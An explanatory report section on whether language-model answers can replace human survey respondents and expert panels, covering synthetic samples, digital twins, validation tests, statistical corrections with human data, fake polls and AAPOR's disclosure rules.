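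GPT-4o's prompt included the human panel's past median forecasts, along with the central bank's latest press release and recent economic data. Since economic forecasts often change little from one quarter to the next, a rule that repeated the panel's last median might have done nearly as well. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest removing each kind of information in turn, which would show how much the model depends on the panel.

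A model can also combine human forecasters' answers instead of replacing the forecasters. A simple average is hard to improve on, partly because a forecaster's past accuracy doesn't reliably predict their accuracy in the next round. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, gave Alibaba's Qwen the individual forecasts from the European survey for the past three quarters, along with the actual figures, and asked for one combined forecast. Qwen's errors were about 11% smaller than those of the simple average for forecasts one year ahead, but it did not reliably improve on the average two years ahead.

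The one-year gain was fragile and came from GDP growth and unemployment, not inflation. The prompt told the model to weight forecasters by past accuracy, correct for slow reactions and follow recent trends. When Ren and Wang removed any one of these instructions, the gain shrank to 3% or 4%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Leakage could explain some of the gain, too. The prompt included the European Central Bank's name and the date of the forecast, and the rounds went back to 1999. If Qwen had memorized the growth figures for those years, its combined forecasts would be more accurate even if it weighed experts no better than the simple average does. Researchers could rule this out by recording a model's forecasts in each new survey round, before anyone knows the outcome. Graham and colleagues suggest a similar live test for CFOs.

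## Model answers in place of public opinion surveys

Several companies now sell answers from language models as a substitute for asking ordinary people in opinion polls and market research. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) notes that one of them, Simile, raised 100 million US dollars in February 2026. People who pay for a poll want to know how many people hold each view and which groups they belong to, whereas a good average is often enough for someone who hires an expert panel. A model that gets the spread of answers wrong therefore fails at the main task of a poll.

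### How a synthetic sample is made

A synthetic sample usually starts with real people. Verasight, a US company that sells surveys, based one on 1,500 American adults from its online panel. The usual procedure is:

1. Researchers write a profile of each person from facts that the person has already given, such as age, race, education and party.
2. A program puts each profile in a separate prompt with the survey question and tells the model to answer as that person.
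3. The program records the answers and discards any that aren't among the permitted options.
4. It weights the answers, so that groups with too many or too few members in the sample count in proportion to their share of the population.

If y is 1 for people who chose an option and 0 for everyone else, and w is each person's weight, the option's share is

share = Σ w y / Σ w.

Suppose a sample has 60 women and 40 men, but the population is half women and half men. Each woman gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each man 50/40, or 1.25. If the model answers "agree" for 30 of the women and 12 of the men, the raw share is 42% and the weighted share is 40%. Weighting corrects the sample's gender balance but not any errors in the model's answers.

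Verasight then checked the overall percentages, the percentages within subgroups, whether each person's synthetic answer matched their real one, and how the model did on questions that weren't in its training data.

The hope that models could stand in for survey respondents goes back to Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 study, in which simulated votes closely matched real ones. Researchers often call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. Bisbee gave an early warning in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, after having ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo take on personas and rate its feelings towards social and political groups. The ratings were close to people's on average but varied less, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. A pollster who repeated such a survey might mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

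### Why groups look too different and too united

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), which compares synthetic surveys, made with digital twins, with high-quality polls of real people. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, reports that the synthetic respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

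These two errors seem to contradict each other, but both can come from a model that always gives the likeliest answer for a profile. Suppose a poll has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and a model knows exactly how each party divides on two questions. For every member of a party, it gives that party's more common answer:

| | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Everyone who agrees |
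|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Question 1, model | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Question 2, people | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Question 2, model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On question 1, the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100. On question 2, the gap disappears and everyone agrees. More information about the parties wouldn't help, because the model already has the true percentages. The overall figure for question 1 is exactly right because the two parties' errors cancel, so a researcher who checked only that figure would think the model had succeeded.

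Verasight's first test had a milder version of this problem. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the synthetic sample was within four percentage points of the real one on common political questions, but its errors averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an average error of about 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents. Some of the largest errors may come from the human data, since a percentage measured in a subgroup of 30 real respondents has a margin of error of about 18 points.

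Giving the most likely answer makes sense for predicting individuals, because a model that follows the majority matches a random member of the group more often than one that reproduces the group's split. A researcher who takes one model answer per person therefore has to choose between predicting individuals and reproducing the spread of opinion. Asking the model for the probability of each answer avoids this choice. Rating free-text answers by semantic similarity can also recover some of the spread.

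None of this explains why the errors were larger for Republicans and Black adults. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) cites earlier research in which models kept liberal tendencies even when told to answer from other political positions. That could explain the errors about Republicans, but the cause of the errors about Black adults is less clear. Companies often want synthetic respondents for groups that are hard to reach, and a model's errors about those groups are the hardest to check.

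Pew has an interest in the outcome because its work depends on surveying people. Two days before the report came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But university researchers have found much the same errors.

### Comparison with a table of demographics

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model predicts a person's survey answers better than a simple table, called a demographic lookup. The table gives the most common answer among respondents with the same age, sex, education and other characteristics as that person. If too few respondents share all of these characteristics, it uses a broader group. Chen and colleagues used two large surveys, the US General Social Survey (10 questions) and the World Values Survey (16 questions in 63 countries). They built the table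 from half of each survey's respondents and tested it on the other half.

The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. On the US questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best model matched it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2% with the same demographic facts. On the world survey, the table predicted 38.8% correctly and the models between 17.0% and 27.7%. The models' answers were also further from the real ones on average, so near misses on long answer scales alone don't explain their lower accuracy.

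The table had an advantage because it contained thousands of real answers to the same questions as the test. A company asking a new question has no such table, so the benchmark doesn't show that a model would be useless there, only that it adds little about individuals once the data exist. New questions are unlikely to be easier for models, though. Verasight included a new question about housing and zoning in its first test, and reports that accuracy broke down quickly beyond presidential approval and voting intention.

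Chen and colleagues also measured how much the models exaggerate differences between groups. Their measure, eta-squared, is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

The share of variation in answers explained by a person's group is 0% if every group answers alike and 100% if knowing the group is enough to know the answer. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model. In the world survey, people's views on whether government should provide for everyone differed by less than 5 points between education levels, compared with 74 points in a model's answers.

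Part of this exaggeration comes from asking for a single answer. On question 1 in the invented poll, party explains 4% of the variation among people (0.01 / 0.25), but it explains 100% of the variation in a model's answers if the model has the true percentages and always gives the most likely answer. Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt asked the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, which invites the most likely answer. However, the models also exaggerated when they gave a probability for each option, so they probably also overestimate how much groups differ. For Sonnet on the US survey, the median excess in η² was 0.081 with single answers and 0.104 with probabilities.

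Such errors could mislead a company or campaign that uses a synthetic sample to choose whom to target. With single answers from Sonnet, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. Sonnet's answers pointed to the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the world comparisons. Some of those mistakes would hardly matter because the groups barely differ. But in 28% of the world comparisons, Sonnet produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 or less, and a campaign might spend money on a division that is small or nonexistent.

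Better models may not solve the problem. Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations that gave the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer.

### Digital twins that know 500 answers

If demographic facts are too little, one remedy is to tell the model more about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "twin" of each person by giving a model their answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The questions had taken people almost two and a half hours to answer. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on 1,784 of those people and their twins. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

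Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the difference between the two answers, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, how well the twins' answers correlated with people's:

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
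| The model, with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model, with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model, with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from predicting how people answer in general. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it explains only about 4% of the variation among people.

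Averaging the twins' answers did not correct this. Their averages differed from the human ones by 0.352 standard deviations, about the typical error of a random sample of eight people (1/√n standard deviations for n people). Adding more twins does not help, because they share the same bias.

After seeing these results, Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions, which Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a press summary, explains in plain words:

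- Insufficient individuation: the twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: a woman's twin tends to answer as an average woman, not as that particular woman.
- Representation bias: twins are more accurate for people with high education and income.
- Ideological bias: twins are more optimistic than people about technology and human behaviour, for example.
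- Hyper-rationality: twins answer more rationally than people do.

Because Peng and colleagues had not predicted these patterns, other researchers need to confirm them on new data. If the patterns hold, twins are riskier for some uses than for others. For example, a shop that tested a confusing price offer on hyper-rational twins would underestimate how many customers would misread it. Intuition is a poor guide to where twins fail, since the experts Peng and colleagues asked to predict the twins' performance were generally wrong.

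Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They hid 183 questions and had three open-weight models predict each person's answers from the rest. The best versions had an accuracy of 0.788 and a correlation of 0.590, which is three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' studies. More information improved the predictions, though the gains shrank as more was added. Presenting a person's past answers as a dialogue also worked better than summarising them as a character sketch.

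The type of question probably explains much of the difference. The German survey covers jobs, families, household equipment and how people spend their time, and a model can often infer one such fact from several others. Peng and colleagues tested people and their twins in new studies, many with new material. A twin may therefore fill gaps in a questionnaire well but predict poorly how the person will react to something they have never seen.

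Reported correlations also differ because researchers calculate them in different ways. Peng and colleagues compared people on the same question, whereas the interview study by Park and colleagues compared each person's answers across questions. If nearly everyone likes holidays more than queues, a model that predicts this preference for everyone gets a high correlation across questions, even with no information about the individual.

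### Which design do people prefer?

Kuric and colleagues collected 29 real tests, with 78 tasks in total, in which 2,073 people had chosen their favourite of two or more designs, such as app screens, layouts or illustrations. GPT-4.1 saw the same images and answered for an audience with the same characteristics.

The model's most popular design was also people's favourite in 53% of tasks. Rank agreement, which is the share of options that had the same place in both rankings (not a correlation), averaged 0.53. With n options, random choice would score 1/n on either measure. The model's simulated audience chose an average of 2.6 different options per task, so random choice would probably have scored about 0.4. The model therefore did only slightly better than guessing, and with 78 tasks the 53% is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

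The newer GPT-5.2 picked people's favourite in 65% of tasks. Kuric and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in their tests and conclude that it did not improve the match. That conclusion is too strong, since 78 tasks are too few to rule out a useful improvement.

It isn't fair to expect a perfect score, because each test had only about 71 people. If 55% of the public prefers one of two designs, two groups of 71 will have the same favourite only about 68% of the time. But most human preferences in these tests were clearer than that, so the highest realistic score was probably well above 65%.

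Kuric and colleagues found that the same model could make preferences either too even or too uniform. They measured this with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log n,

where p is each option's share of the choices and n the number of options. H is 1 if every option is equally popular and 0 if everyone chooses the same one. The table gives the averages and, to make them easier to picture, a split between two options with about the same entropy:

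| Who answered | Entropy | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 72–28 |
| GPT-4.1, answering for 20 people at once | 0.93 | 65–35 |
| GPT-4.1, answering for one person at a time | 0.28 | 95–5 |

Simulating 20 people in one request came much closer to people's choices than simulating each person in a separate conversation. The distribution of choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks with the single request and in 91% with separate conversations. The single request produced a varied list, perhaps because the model had learned that audiences disagree. The choices it had already written were also in its context. In separate conversations, the model had no access to the other choices and gave nearly the same answer every time.

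The variety in the group version's answers is a poor guide to how divided the public is. It remained when the researchers lowered the temperature, so it did not come mainly from random draws, and it remained when they removed the details about the audience. A designer who saw a 65–35 split in these answers might think the choice hardly mattered when people actually had a clear favourite, and one who saw a 95–5 split might drop a design that more than a quarter of customers preferred.

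Repeating the simulation wouldn't reveal either mistake. Three runs of the whole set did not differ significantly. Reasons from other versions of the simulation had a similarity of about 0.9 to the main version's reasons, but only about 0.7 to people's. Some of the model's reasons cited the good visibility of buttons that were identical in every design.

Kuric and colleagues all work for UXtweak, which runs the platform that supplied the tests. The company has a commercial interest in research with real users, but it also gave the study tests that organisations had commissioned for their own decisions, which are hard to get elsewhere.

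### The 2026 Senate races

Election results can test synthetic polls without relying on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with same-day polling averages in 14 races, using the two-party margin, the gap between the Democrat and the Republican. The synthetic polls had a root mean square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the averages. This measure gives large misses extra weight. An error of 8.3 points on the margin means that each candidate's share is off by about 4 points.

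The result favours real polls, but not decisively. If the two methods were equally accurate and made independent errors, a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of 14-race comparisons. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic polls do badly. Since election results are public, a company that sells synthetic polls could respond by publishing its forecasts before the next vote.

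Besides polling averages, another useful comparison is a forecast based on how the state or district voted last time. Many local races have few polls or none, and an error of 8.3 points might be acceptable there if nothing else were available, but past results usually are. Like Chen and colleagues' demographic table, such a forecast would show whether the model adds anything to data that people already have.

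### Where synthetic samples have worked

Models do best on overall percentages. On the US survey, Chen and colleagues asked models for probabilities and found a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023 between the models' answers and people's, which they describe as essentially the human distribution. On a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.011 could mean that people split 50–50 and the model 62–38. That 12-point error might be acceptable for an early look at a question, but a pollster with 1,000 real respondents would expect to be off by no more than about 3 points.

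The better results also tend to concern familiar topics. Verasight's synthetic sample came within about four points on Donald Trump's approval rating, which polls measure constantly. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a study in which GPT-4's judgements of the similarity between car brands agreed with human data more than 75% of the time. People have written a great deal about both subjects, and a model can repeat a widely known pattern without simulating anyone.

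The other common ingredient is human data on a closely related question. In another study that Kinzinger and Hartmann review, GPT's estimates of what people would pay for product features were often inaccurate, and some had the wrong sign. After training on real choices between products of the same type, the model got the signs right and the amounts roughly right. In two studies, combining real and generated choices reduced the human data needed for the same precision by 25% to 80%.

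However, Kuric and colleagues note that the training on product choices improved estimates for new features of the same product but worsened them for different products. A company that already surveys its customers about toothpaste could probably survey fewer of them about a new flavour by using a model. If it then launched a toothbrush, it would need new human answers to check whether the model still worked.

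## Testing, correcting and disclosing model answers used in place of people

A company that wants to use a model in place of people has to collect some human answers first to find out whether the model is good enough. Fifty to a hundred items can be enough for this test, and the company can also use the same answers to correct part of the model's error.

### Leaving out one expert at a time

A kappa of 0.6 doesn't settle whether a model can replace an expert, because there is no agreed pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators (people who label or rate items) and 50 to 100 items that they have all judged:

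1. Leave out one expert, say Anna.
2. For each item, work out how well Anna's answer matches the remaining experts' answers, and how well the model's answer matches them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model matched at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna matched at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of employing her. If it is, the model beats Anna.
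5. Repeat this for every expert, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Anna and the model judge 100 pairs of texts. The model matches the other experts better on 15 pairs, Anna matches them better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model scores 80% and Anna 85%. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, at 0.2 for experts. Under that allowance the model counts as beating Anna, although she scored slightly higher, because a model that was really 20 points worse than her would do this well less than 1% of the time. Under the allowance of 0.1 that they use for crowd workers, the model would not beat her.

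The test is therefore easiest to pass where people are most expensive. That makes sense for routine work on a fixed budget, but less sense in a hospital, where experts are expensive partly because mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues suggest that users in high-stakes settings require the model to beat more than half the experts.

They tried the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the data sets, and with four worked examples added to the prompt, at least one passed on a ninth. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the models were worse than people, because only about two people had judged each MT-Bench item, and leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with.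 The test is also harder to pass when experts often disagree, whatever the quality of the model.

A passing result applies only to the model and the question tested. In describing photographs of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none. All the models that could read images passed the test for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on shape features, such as an irregular border.

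Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. Because such a judge's answers don't show when people disagree, the researchers suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks in which minority views matter.

Many panels divide the items among their experts, so no group of experts has judged all the same items. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) adapts the test to this situation. It repeatedly draws a few human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the mixed group agrees about as well as the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

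With AHP, there can be too few items for either test. Srđević's six challenges make only 15 pairs, which is far too few. The solar study's 14 criteria would make 91 pairs if the experts compared all of them. That is enough, but pairs that share a criterion aren't independent, so the result would look more certain than it is.

### Correcting the model with a few human answers

A model that fails the test can still be useful if people's answers show how far off it is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the model's average over many cases. It then adds the average gap between human and model answers on the few cases that people have also answered:

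estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

Here f is the model's answer, y is the person's answer, N is the number of cases the model answered and n is the number that people answered too.

Suppose researchers use a model to predict how 10,000 residents would answer a survey, and 70% of the predicted answers support a new waste plant. The researchers then pick 100 of these residents at random and ask them. Of the 100, 58 say yes, but the model had predicted yes for 68. The model's figure is 10 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the residents is 70 − 10 = 60%.

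The model gave these 100 people a lower figure (68%) than it gave residents in general (70%), which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents. The correction therefore raises the human figure by two points, from 58% to 60%. This helps only if the model's answers distinguish supporters from opponents to some extent.

The table shows how much depends on that ability. In both rows, people say yes 58% of the time and the model says yes 68% of the time, but the model's answers match individual people's answers more often in the first row. The 100 human answers alone would have a margin of error of 9.7 points.

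| Matching answers, out of 100 | Correlation | Margin with the full correction | Margin with the best weight | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.59 | 8.5 points | 7.8 points | 153 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 12.2 points | 9.6 points | 102 |

With the weaker model, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model, because most of the two-point adjustment is noise. A refined version multiplies the adjustment by a weight, which is small when the model is uninformative. If the model has answered very many cases and r is the correlation between its answers and people's, the result with the best weight is worth

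n / (1 − r²)

human answers. Since r² is the share of the variation among people that the model explains, a model that explains none of it adds nothing.

Peng and colleagues' digital twins reached a correlation of 0.197, which makes 100 human answers equivalent to 104. The best twins in Kinzinger and Hartmann's German study reached 0.590, which makes 100 equivalent to 153. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the gain from adding 10,000 model answers to 100 human ones at about 15%. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

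Without human answers, the researchers couldn't calculate the correction. They would have only the 70%, and asking the model about 50,000 residents would give a margin of error of 0.4 points around a number that is probably about 10 points too high.

The people who answer must also come from the same population as the model's cases, an assumption that Tigre and Souto find in every version of the method. They also describe a study in which a correction calculated for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5%. This could happen in the waste plant example if the model was right about women but 20 points too high for men, because subtracting 10 points from everyone would make the women's figure 10 points too low.

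The method suits panels with many items to judge. For example, specialists could score 50 randomly chosen research proposals while a model scores all 1,000, and the researchers could then use the specialists' scores to correct the model's average. The method is little use for weighting six criteria, because these form only 15 pairs, and once specialists have compared them all, no comparisons remain for the model.

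### Trust, correct or walk away

In September 2026, Tigre and Souto proposed a rule for deciding whether to trust a synthetic panel, correct it or walk away from it. They distinguish two kinds of error. The panel may contain the wrong people, such as too many young city dwellers, which reweighting can fix, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. The rule runs three checks, starting with those that need no human answers:

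| Check | Continue | Be cautious | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: share of the synthetic panel that is still effective after reweighting it to match real customers | above 10% | 1% to 10% | below 1% |
| Stability: lowest rank correlation between different models' orderings of the subgroups | above 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 | below 0.50 |
| Calibration: slope of human answers against the model's, within each subgroup | 0.5 to 1.5 | outside that range | slopes with opposite signs |

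A slope of 1 means when the model's answer is one point higher for one person than for another, the real answer is also one point higher on average. A slope of 0 means the model's answers don't help predict people's.

The first two checks can rule a panel out, but trusting one always requires human answers. In Tigre and Souto's own data, for example, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all correctly ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans by warmth towards the Democratic Party. But on a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' real average was 73, while GPT-3.5's estimate was 90 and Falcon-40B's was 55. Agreement on the order was also weak evidence because there were only three groups.

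Correction requires still more. The researchers need a full list of everyone they invited, with facts about each person and a record of who replied. The estimate is then the average, over everyone invited, of

μ + R (y − μ) / π,

where μ is a predicted answer based partly on the model's, π is the estimated probability that the person would reply, and R is 1 for people who replied and 0 for the rest. Someone with a 20% chance of replying counts five times in the correction, to stand in for similar people who stayed silent. If everyone is equally likely to reply and μ is simply the model's answer, this is the same as prediction-powered inference.

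Tigre and Souto tested the correction by hiding some real answers in two data sets and estimating the averages from the rest. When the chance that an answer was missing depended only on facts in the data, the error was at most 0.03 points on the 0–100 scale. The error was 5.3 to 5.7 points when that chance depended on the hidden answer itself, as when people who dislike a party avoid questions about it, and the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value less than 1% of the time. Adding a model doesn't solve this problem, which ordinary surveys also have.

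The rule gave different verdicts for the same digital twins, which used GPT-4.1-mini, depending on which shoppers were included. On whether 2,058 people would buy grocery products at given prices, the slopes were 0.80 to 0.93 and the overall purchase rate was one percentage point off (43.1% instead of 44.1%), so the verdict was "trust". For high-income shoppers alone, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28, and the verdict changed to "correct". Neither data set recorded who had been invited, so nobody could have made that correction, and how well it works with real non-response is still unknown.

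The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the paper doesn't apply them consistently. In a worked example, it abandons the model's answers because of a slope of 0.48, yet it recommends only correcting the answers for high-income shoppers, where the slopes are much lower. A company using the rule should therefore set its own limits before seeing the results. Tigre and Souto also withdrew an earlier correction method after finding that its key term cancelled out algebraically. The method had often seemed to work because the corrected figures came mostly from the human answers.

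### When readers take model answers for opinion

Around March 2026, the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. The organisation Heartland Forward had commissioned the figure from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI agents. According to *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), from the poll-averaging website FiftyPlusOne, Axios wrote it up like any other poll, while a note at the bottom of the release explained the method. FiftyPlusOne found another such "poll" the same week. The 88% may be accurate, but checking it would require asking people.

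Two cases show how widely fabricated polls can be cited when they go unchecked, although neither polling firm is known to have used AI. In August, the mayor of Los Angeles cited a poll by Median Strategies as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the firm then admitted inventing it. In October, Wedgewood Polls also admitted fabrication, after the *New York Times* had cited about 15 of its polls. According to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026), the newspaper had asked Wedgewood who its pollsters were, how it drew its samples and who paid for them, and the firm had answered several of its questions.

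Wedgewood's numbers also appeared in chatbots' answers. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, was monitoring how seven AI platforms answered voters' questions about 63 close races, and found the fake pollster in answers about 15 of them. FiftyPlusOne worries about a loop in which synthetic polls learn from published polls that are themselves synthetic. The chatbots' answers document only the part of that loop where false figures are presented as information, and the use of those answers to produce the next poll remains hypothetical.

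The same could happen with expert opinion. When Gemini endorsed statements from consensus documents that were probably in its training data, its answers may only have repeated the views of the experts who wrote them. A ministry that presented such answers as a new panel's verdict would be counting the same experts twice. This risk is also hypothetical so far, but the double counting would be hard to notice because the answers would look sensible and agree with the literature.

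False consensus is well documented in experiments. Pew's synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal, and Lorenz and Fritz's virtual experts converged on a misreading of the question. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with a large US survey on 52 attitude questions and found that the models also misrepresented how people's opinions on different subjects were related.

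Model answers are especially likely to miss minority views. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, attribute this partly to developers training public models to avoid controversial positions. They also expect synthetic answers to be least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach. The distortion is documented, but bad policies or products resulting from it remain hypothetical.

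A virtual panel is also hard to question. Wedgewood admitted the fraud after FiftyPlusOne examined its raw data and asked for an explanation, but a virtual panel has no interviews to examine. Researchers can ask the model for its reasons, but these may be invented. GPT-4.1, for example, praised designs for their visible buttons, although the buttons were identical in every design. The model also cannot take responsibility for bad advice as a named specialist can, so the people who ran it must. A serious dispute over who is responsible for a virtual panel's advice is still hypothetical.

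### Replace people, supplement them or only run pilots

The best argument for replacement is that some models have passed a fair test. If a model agrees with the other experts as closely as a typical expert does, hiring one more expert adds little, and the savings could pay for a much larger study. Human data also have flaws. Polls of people face fake participants and answers written by AI, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

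Supporters can also argue that the published evidence understates how well synthetic respondents perform. The market research firm NAXION points out in *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* that most independent studies test respondents the researchers made themselves with a general-purpose model. Vendors rarely let outsiders test their products. NAXION concedes that those products may not be much better. And if synthetic respondents should replace people only where they have been validated, a product that no outsider has tested doesn't meet that standard.

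Validation also goes out of date. Rothschild and colleagues warn that developers update models without notice and that success on one task doesn't carry over to another. Replacing people with a model is therefore easiest to defend for narrow, stable tasks with a fixed model version, such as checking thousands of replies against written definitions, and hardest for measuring opinions, which change.

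The correction formula supports the case for using model answers to supplement human data rather than replace it. With enough human answers, model answers can make an estimate more precise, and giving them a weight close to zero limits the damage if the model turns out to be poor. Whether the gain justifies the extra work depends on how much it costs to interview more people. A 15% gain on 100 people is the same as interviewing 15 more, which is cheap in an online panel, as Rothschild and colleagues note of such panels generally. The same gain is worth much more if the 100 people are surgeons, who cost more to interview.

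The case for using models only in pilots is that mistakes there do little harm, because people still give the answers used in the final results. Rothschild and colleagues, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), see particularly serious risks in any use beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. A model can fill in a draft questionnaire hundreds of times and reveal questions that lead nowhere or take too long. But a pilot with a model can miss problems, because the model may easily answer a question that confuses real respondents.

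Some of this disagreement would remain even if models became very accurate. FiftyPlusOne argues that a poll exists to let people speak, so a prediction of what they would say isn't a poll, however accurate. It excludes mixtures of human and model answers for the same reason. This reasoning is strong for public opinion and for value judgements, such as how to weigh safety against cost, because residents may want a say in the answer or at least someone to hold responsible for it. The argument is much weaker for deciding whether a summary contains an error.

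### What researchers have to disclose

Pew doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, and its September 2026 report by Smith and others answers "Not Really" to the question of whether AI can stand in for survey-takers. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is closer to the view that synthetic respondents can supplement human ones. Its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* argues that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. But NORC's Leah Christian also co-wrote a talk on combining synthetic respondents with human panels, listed in the August conference programme of the American Statistical Association (2026). Earlier slides by Christian and other NORC researchers, *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024), looked at whether models could speed up the design of open-ended questions.

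AAPOR's members wrote rules for synthetic answers into their code of ethics in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings are participants or respondents, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. When they release results, they must disclose:

- whether the sample is AI-generated, and how they produced the answers;
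- in a mixed sample, that not all the participants were human;
- the number of human responses;
- what the AI did, and whether and how people checked its output;
- the limitations of the design, including those of the AI tools.

They may say that the AI's tasks or the checks on it are unknown. Under these rules, a company can publish a simulation but can't call it a poll.

Rothschild and colleagues add that synthetic answers can't have a margin of error. They advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because these aren't independent and a large number means little. Their own sample statement, however, begins with "500 synthetic responses". They list the model's name and version, the settings and the prompts as further disclosures, which they urge journals to require. Treating these only as further disclosures seems too lenient, since a different version or prompt can change the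 results.

In 2024 ESOMAR, the international association for market research, published 20 questions for buyers to ask suppliers of AI-based services, including one about how people oversee the system. These questions help honest suppliers more than they stop dishonest ones, since Wedgewood also answered questions about its methods. AAPOR's Code has limited force too. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the Code, but its complaints procedure concerns the work of those who have signed up to it, and AAPOR doesn't certify anyone's competence.

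AAPOR defines survey research broadly, to include collecting information about the attitudes of groups. A city that has a model weight criteria for a waste plant may therefore be doing survey research without thinking of it that way. If the city calls the result the view of an expert panel, readers will assume that experts took part. The city could disclose the model's role in a short note: "One language model produced these weights, and no human expert took part. The appendix gives the model's version, the prompts and all its answers. The planning department is responsible for how the weights are used."
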